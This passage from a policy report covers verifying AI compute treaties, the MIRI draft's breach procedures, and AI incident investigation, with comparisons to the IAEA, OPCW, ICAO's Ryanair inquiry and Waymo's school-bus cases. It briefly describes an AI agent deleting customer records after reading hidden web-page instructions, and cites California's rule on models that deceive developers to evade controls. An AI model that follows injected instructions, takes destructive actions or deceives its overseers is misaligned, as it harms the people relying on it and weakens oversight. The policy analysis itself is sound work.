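The improvement also depends on the tests failing for different reasons. A large weather simulation might use power much as a training run does, so two instruments that both measure power could both give a false alarm. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, only about 45 per cent of the sites flagged twice would be in breach. Re-running the declared work is a better second check, because it examines the computing itself.

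The choice of sites matters as much as the quality of the tests. If one in five of the sites inspectors chose using intelligence were in breach, an alarm from the first test alone would be correct about 96 per cent of the time. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would therefore be much more reliable than routine inspections. But the intelligence would come largely from American and Chinese services, so an accused state could object that its rival had chosen the target. Iran makes this complaint about the documents the IAEA received from Israel.

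### How sure a public accusation needs to be

How certain a body needs to be depends on how much harm a false accusation would do. If a false accusation does *k* times as much harm as a correct one does good, an accusation is worth making only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). With a 31 per cent chance of being right, a public accusation would make sense only if a false one did less than half as much harm as a correct one did good. With an 89 per cent chance, it would make sense even if a false one did up to eight times as much harm.

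If an accusation might provoke an attack on a data centre, a false one could easily do a hundred times as much harm as failing to declare a real breach. The body would then need to be about 99 per cent sure before making the accusation. If two tests had made it 89 per cent sure, it would need an alarm from a third independent test that was about 12 times as likely to raise one at a guilty site as at an innocent one.

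The steps that follow an alarm therefore need different levels of certainty. A 31 per cent chance is ample reason to question the host state in private and send inspectors back. At 89 per cent, a body could reasonably tell member governments that a site had failed two tests, and many lawyers would probably accept that level of certainty as "reasonable grounds to believe". Naming a company or a government in public should require more evidence than two instrument readings. A compute body would first need to rule out other explanations, as the OPCW's Syria team did. An operator's refusal to explain would also be some evidence of a breach if the treaty obliged it to answer.

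The draft treaty's standard of proof is vague. It requires "credible information" for a short-notice inspection and "credible evidence" before a state uses force, but it defines neither phrase. An alarm with a 31 per cent chance of being right might well count as credible information, but it would be dangerous if a government also considered it credible evidence.

### Who decides under the MIRI draft

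The draft creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body that runs inspections under a Director-General. Its breach clauses leave several important questions open.

| Question | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a state is in breach? | The Executive Council | Whether a member may vote on its own case |
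| By what vote? | Consensus | What follows if the two members disagree about the facts |
| On what standard of proof? | "Credible" information or evidence, for inspections and for force | Any standard for the finding itself |
| With what publicity? | A state that uses force must publish a statement | Whether the Council publishes its finding or names the violator |
| How does it protect secrets? | Inspectors pass on only what is relevant; the United States and China receive everything the technical body has | How other members could check a finding |

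Consensus would let the United States or China block a finding against itself. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, and both must agree to an inspection of a suspected site. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that Board has a veto. The Council is closer to a Security Council made up of only two permanent members. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

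Scher and colleagues chose this design because they think neither power would join on other terms. They expect both governments to rely mainly on their own intelligence, and the draft lets each act on it. Any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, may take "protective actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft describes these as a last resort, to be used after sanctions and similar measures except in an emergency.

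Proving intent would be easy, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission aims to create superintelligence. The Council reviews each action afterwards, again by consensus. A government that had just attacked a data centre could therefore be the first to say publicly who had broken the agreement.

One clause might let the staff speak publicly, since it allows the Director-General to release detailed information from reviews of AI models if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The clause would allow a warning about a dangerous model, but it is a weak basis for reporting who trained it.

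Publicity matters because shame may be the main penalty available. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that, under an agreement in which no country can switch off another's chips, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Keeping a finding confidential would then remove most of the reason to comply, unless it leaked or other governments learned of it. Cankaya's system has this weakness, because the two sides would share the results confidentially. That protects commercial and military secrets, and it may be the only arrangement both would accept, but it lets the two governments decide whether anyone else hears of a breach.

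### How quickly a finding would have to come

The OPCW's Syria team spent nine months on its first report, and the IAEA's Board made a referral fifteen months after its latest finding against Iran. An AI agreement might not allow that much time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A rival that secretly resumed work late in the pause would have far more computing power than at the start and would catch up with the frozen leader sooner. In the example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause and 5.7 months if it resumed two years later.

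As the time available for a response shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive and therefore more expensive. Gan calculates that after about 19 months, monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to one of the countries. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would not be worth signing if it cost twice as much.

Gan's figures in months depend on payoffs and growth rates assumed for illustration, so the mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. Gan applies the mechanism to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

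A body that had to run two tests, hear the accused's reply and vote within six months would be much faster than most of the monitoring bodies described so far. The MIRI draft sets suitably short deadlines for states, which must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain themselves within five days, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call. But it sets no deadline for the Council's own decision, the stage at which the IAEA lost most of its time.

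### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind its inspectors, cameras and seals, and much of that equipment may have an AI counterpart. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed whether 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate nuclear programmes could apply to AI. Monitoring would also be easier because few companies make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's status would complicate any treaty, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear facilities there under an arrangement with the United States.

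There are several good reasons for scepticism:

- Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few uses besides bombs and naval reactors. An AI chip does ordinary commercial work almost all the time, so a breach usually lies in what the chip did, and inspectors have to reconstruct it.
- Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit that was sensible when governments signed could soon be far too high.
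- Inspectors who can see enough of a data centre to verify its work might also see trade secrets or military ones. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, go further and argue that it explains why arms control is rare at all.

Harack and colleagues think these obstacles can be overcome. They expect verification to become possible within a few years, although they assume that training will spread over many small data centres, that algorithms will improve quickly and that a treaty will cover even secret government uses. But this is a forecast about technology, and it is more persuasive about the instruments than about the politics.

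The strongest objection to the analogy is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from full inspections. An AI agreement would need to focus its inspections on the most powerful countries, because they would be the most able to break the limits. The IAEA's Board has found Iran, Libya and North Korea in non-compliance, but it has never had to vote on whether the United States or China had broken a safeguards agreement covering its most advanced weapons work.

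The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent. Scher and colleagues borrow the treaties' rule that each side verifies the other. The treaties had no neutral body to declare a breach, so each government decided for itself when to accuse the other. In 2019 the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian non-compliance, which Russia denied. A compute agreement built on the same plan would produce plenty of accusations, all from interested parties.

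### Staff, members or shared data

Staff could publish findings themselves, as the OPCW's Syria team does. They could begin with a limited statement, for example that a named site had done more computing than its operator declared. This origin statement would not identify the customer, and staff could make it soon after the second test. Governments could then investigate the customer or authorise the staff to do so.

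The staff would need protection from the two main powers. Under the MIRI draft, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once. If renewal needs consensus, as the draft's general rule suggests, a Director-General who embarrassed either power could expect to lose the job after the first term. A single term of six or seven years would remove that pressure. The staff would still depend on the accused government for access to its data centres.

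A majority vote among many members, with no veto, could produce a finding against a great power. This worked against Syria at the OPCW and Iran at the IAEA, but neither is a great power. The United States and China would probably refuse to join a body where other countries could outvote them on their most valuable industry.

A compromise would be to let a staff finding stand unless the Council agreed to reject it, so that the accused could not block it alone. The World Trade Organization adopts the rulings of its dispute panels this way. However, the United States still obstructed the system by refusing to approve new appeal judges, and in 2019 the appeals body no longer had enough members to hear cases. Any rule that limits a great power's veto over findings would also have to limit its veto over appointments.

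The remaining option is to share the data and leave the verdict to governments, as the test-ban organisation does. The MIRI draft comes close, since its technical body must give all its data, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Neither government would have to accept anybody else's judgement, and the staff would seldom have to accuse a member. This is probably the easiest arrangement to negotiate for a first agreement between two rivals.

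Leaving governments to judge breaches for themselves would work less well for countries other than the United States and China. The test-ban organisation can give its measurements to every member, but data-centre logs contain too many secrets to share with a hundred governments. If Washington accused Beijing of a prohibited training run, other countries would have to decide which of the two to believe without seeing the logs.

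## Investigating AI incidents: causes, responsibility and public blame

An incident inquiry starts with harm, and often nobody has broken a rule, whereas inspectors who verify a limit on AI computing start with a rule and look for a breach. In July 2026 a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle struck a driverless taxi that had already stopped. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that operates the taxi, had to report the crash to the US road-safety regulator because the cyclist went to hospital. If Waymo's account is right, its car did nothing wrong. *The Machine Record*, a case database, reproduces that account in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

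Even when an AI system causes the harm, several parties may have contributed. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, deletes a company's customer records. The developer may have trained the model badly, or the company may have given the agent permissions it did not need. An employee may have typed an ambiguous request, or an outsider may have hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read. Unlike a rocket, which has one launch crew even if that crew is hard to find, the deletion could have all four causes at once.

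### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out while children get on or off. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of the company's cars driving around a stopped bus. Waymo told the regulator it had fixed the software in all affected cars by 17 November, and filed a formal recall in December.

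On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier evaluation happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

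| What they need to establish | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a car passed a stopped bus | Video, witnesses | School districts, police, the public |
| Whether the lights or stop arm were on at that moment | The same video, the car's cameras | School districts, Waymo |
| Which software the car was running | Version records | Waymo |
| What the car detected, and why it kept going | Sensor recordings, logs | Waymo |
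| Whether an employee advised the car remotely | Messages between the car and staff | Waymo |
| Why the fix did not prevent it | Test results, records of changes | Waymo |

Outsiders can establish the first two points, which are enough to name Waymo, since it develops the software and runs the fleet. Almost all the evidence about causes is in the company's files. NHTSA can compel an American company to hand over those files, but an international body would have to rely on the company's government to get them.

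Waymo's fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it. If, to use invented numbers, its cars illegally passed 10 school buses in the million miles before the fix and 12 in the two million miles after it, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 10 to 6 per million miles. The regulator needs to know how often the cars met school buses, and the public cannot see even the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but this is weak evidence that the fix worked, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

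The case also raises the question of whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. If one software fault made many cars pass buses, the regulator could record many traffic violations or a single defect. The OSCE's totals of ceasefire violations in Ukraine had the same ambiguity.

### Logs in many hands

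Waymo controls its whole system, but most AI products depend on several companies. One firm may train a model, another may run it on rented computers, and a third may build it into a product. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single company can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

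According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators would need activity logs, which include the standing instructions the operator gave the model. They would also need documents describing the system and its changes, and information about the tools the agent could use. With enough of this material, they could rerun the incident and see whether the agent repeated its mistake.

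Much of the evidence about an AI incident is confidential, and some may no longer exist. Full logs contain users' private conversations, so companies have good reasons to delete them after a while. A company that expects an investigation also has an incentive to destroy evidence, and outsiders may not be able to tell why it deleted its logs.

### How aviation separates causes from blame

People who want better AI investigations often look to aviation. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. The state where an accident happened normally investigates it, rather than ICAO, and the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can take part. A state whose citizens died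 can also send an expert, who may visit the scene and receive the final report, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains.

The sole purpose of an aircraft accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, according to ICAO's description of its *Annex 13* (2024). Courts can still assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires their proceedings to be separate from the investigation. The usual reason is that pilots and mechanics are more willing to admit mistakes to someone who is not trying to punish them. Investigators have 30 days to produce a preliminary report. They should publish a final report within 12 months, or an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from IFALPA, the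 international pilots' association.

A no-blame report on an air accident still identifies the airline and the aircraft, and it may conclude that a mechanic fitted the wrong part, but it leaves open whether anybody should pay damages or go to prison. An AI investigation could work the same way. However, few companies develop the leading models, and if investigators traced a disaster to how one of them had trained its model, most readers would take the report as an accusation.

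The aviation system works less well than its reputation suggests. Only 48 per cent of accidents since 2018 have a published final report, according to figures from the airlines' association IATA cited in CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft writes that suspected hostile acts account for a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report, and that the investigating state has a conflict of interest when its own agencies are implicated.

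### Ryanair flight 4978

On 23 May 2021 a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius was crossing Belarus when an air traffic controller falsely told the crew there was a bomb on board. The plane diverted to Minsk, where the authorities arrested Raman Pratasevich, a dissident journalist, and his girlfriend, Sofia Sapega.

If this had been an accident, Belarus would have led the investigation under Annex 13. Other states asked ICAO to step in, and four days later its Council, the governing body of 36 member states, decided by majority to investigate the facts under a separate power in the convention. ICAO staff visited Poland, Lithuania and Belarus that August.

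ICAO sent the first report to its members on 17 January 2022. The team found that the bomb threat was "deliberately false" but was "unable to attribute the commission of this act" to any person or state (quoted in Harrison, 2022, *ICAO Report says Ryanair bomb threat ‘deliberately false’*). RFE/RL reported that Belarus had withheld crucial information. The controller had not returned from his summer leave, and officials in Minsk said they did not know where he was.

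The Council discussed the report two weeks later and did not accuse Belarus either, according to AIN's *ICAO Report on Ryanair Diversion to Minsk Is Missing Key Facts* (2022). ICAO (2022) announced that the Council had asked the team to continue working because new information was emerging. Poland had already said it had an account from a direct witness, and that month American prosecutors had charged four Belarusian officials with conspiracy to commit aircraft piracy.

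The witness was the missing controller. ICAO's team interviewed him by video on 2 June 2022, with American help, and he gave them a recording he had secretly made on his phone in the control room. The following times are in UTC and come from the team's final report, ICAO's *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 07:00 | The head of the air traffic service brings a stranger into the control centre; a supervisor says a Ryanair plane has a bomb on board | Controller |
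| 07:29 | The plane leaves Athens | Flight records |
| 09:25 | A bomb threat reaches Minsk airport by email | Belarus, without server logs |
| 09:30 | The controller tells the crew about the bomb | Radio transcript |
| 09:47 | The crew declares an emergency and diverts to Minsk | Radio transcript |
| 09:56 | The sender's account emails the threat to Minsk | Swiss records |
| 10:15 | The plane lands | Radio transcript |

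The Swiss records show only one email to Minsk, sent 26 minutes after the crew heard about the bomb. The team already knew this in January, but Belarus claimed that it had received an earlier copy and had since erased the server logs under its data retention policy. The controller's account was far more damaging because he said the warning came before the plane took off. He also said that a stranger, whom he took for an officer of the Belarusian security service, the KGB, told him "Let's make it red" when the pilots asked how serious the threat was.

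The investigators still did not name the Belarusian government as the perpetrator. In the final report they wrote that an "unidentified individual" had instructed the control centre to pass on the false threat, and that people with enough authority to enter the centre appeared to have been involved. They also found no evidence that a fighter jet had escorted the plane to Minsk, contrary to many news reports. The jet was 55 kilometres away when the plane landed, and the crew never saw it.

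In July 2022, ICAO's Council condemned the Government of Belarus for "committing an act of unlawful interference" and found that the crew had received the threat on the instructions of senior Belarusian officials, according to ICAO (2022). Russia's representative objected strongly to naming Belarus but had no veto. The Council reported Belarus's breaches to ICAO's assembly of all members and sent the findings to the UN Secretary-General.

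The team's mandate was the same in January and July, and Belarus was no more cooperative, so the main change was the new witness. The political climate may have helped too, since Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, partly from Belarusian territory, and Belarus had less diplomatic support by July. Either way, ICAO could not have reached its conclusion in January without evidence held by governments that were already accusing Belarus.

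The division of labour resembles the IAEA's. ICAO's verdict on who was responsible also came late, long after Britain and the European Union had told airlines to avoid Belarusian airspace.

In March 2026 the ICAO Council amended Annex 13 to deal with conflicts of interest (ICAO, 2026). The changes take effect on 23 November 2028, according to a reprint of the announcement (ATC News, *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*, 2026). A state whose impartiality is in doubt may hand its investigation to another state, or invite ICAO or other governments to observe. These steps are optional, so a government with something to hide can decline them. The clarification that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay is probably more useful.

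### Which reporting rules make names public

Governments have begun to require companies to report AI incidents, but most reports go to officials rather than the public. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions and deadlines.

| Scheme | What has to be reported | To whom, and when | Are names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | National authorities, within 2 to 15 days | The Act does not require it |
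| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | The Act does not require it |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models | State emergency office, within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | No, only anonymised yearly summaries |
| OECD framework | AI incidents, under a common definition | Voluntary | Depends on who uses it |
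| NHTSA's order on automated vehicles | Certain crashes | NHTSA | The company's, with some details removed |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses | Anyone can submit | Yes, as allegations |

Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices, was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Companies have ten days to report a death, and the shortest deadline is for disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission listed accountability and public trust among its reasons for the rule in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In the draft, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was trying to align its monitoring with the framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.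 The framework lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries can be compared. One criterion is whether the AI system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it.

California's law covers some events that hurt nobody. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. The EU's rules for high-risk systems count an event as a serious incident only if it causes actual harm, so a company might have to report the same deception in California but not under those rules.

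Naming a company publicly does not amount to blaming it. The Miami Beach report names Waymo, although Waymo says another driver caused the crash. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, describes harms as "alleged" because its editors rely largely on news coverage and submissions.

Confidential reports are probably franker, particularly about near misses that outsiders would never have discovered. But readers cannot spot a repeat offender in an anonymised summary, because one company with three incidents looks the same as three companies with one each. Regulators could publish names only after a serious harm and keep near-miss reports confidential, which would preserve most of the benefit of both approaches.

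### Proposals for an international incident body

As of December 2026, no international body investigates AI incidents. The channel the United States and China announced in September is only for telling each other about incidents. Researchers have proposed institutions that come closer. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an International AI Organization, modelled partly on ICAO, that would certify whether governments regulate AI to an agreed standard. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. Both plans concern general oversight, and neither would set up a team to establish the cause of a particular incident.

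An incident body modeled on Annex 13 would leave each investigation to one state and give the others a right to take part. This would suit accidents, which neither the company nor its government wanted. It would also cost little, and a government could join without accepting anyone else's judgment of its conduct.

There are three serious objections:

- The state where the harm occurs would lead the inquiry, but the logs would often be in the United States or China. After a plane crash the wreckage is usually at the scene. A hospital in Kenya that used an American model would have little more than the model's answers.
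- Developers and their governments would resist opening the most advanced models to foreign investigators, for commercial and military reasons.
- Countries have not agreed on what an incident is. Under Annex 13 they share a definition of an accident, and it does not depend on who built the aircraft.

Letting the developer's state examine the model while foreign observers watch, as ICAO's amendment now suggests for conflicts of interest, could ease the first two. That would work for a faulty product, but not if the developer's state had caused the incident deliberately, as the Ryanair case shows.

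### Proposals for attributing cyberattacks

A stolen AI model or an attack carried out by AI agents raises the question of who did it, which accident investigators leave to others. Governments have faced that question over ordinary cyberattacks for years. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an independent organisation, like the IAEA, to investigate attacks and publish the evidence against the states responsible. The same year the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a more detailed plan in a study commissioned by Microsoft. RAND proposed a consortium of technical and legal experts with no formal government representatives, so that no government could veto a finding.

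The argument for such a body is that people may believe an international institution where they would distrust a powerful government, and Chaudoin and Lim's surveys support this. But governments have created neither organisation and still make their own accusations, sometimes together. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world the previous June.

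The most important objection is that the best evidence is often secret. An intelligence agency that has broken into the attackers' computers may be certain who they are, but publishing the proof would reveal how it knows. A consortium that excluded governments would have no right to that evidence, and including them would still mean trusting whatever they chose to share. Microsoft also has an interest in the subject, since many attacks exploit faults in its products.

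Technical evidence of a cyberattack is easier to fake than the sarin chemistry the OPCW relied on in Syria. An attacker can copy another group's code, work during its office hours and leave comments in its language. A careful body would therefore often have to stop at stating the attack's origin, such as which server it came from or whose tools it used. That would still help a country without its own intelligence service, although the server may belong to another victim.
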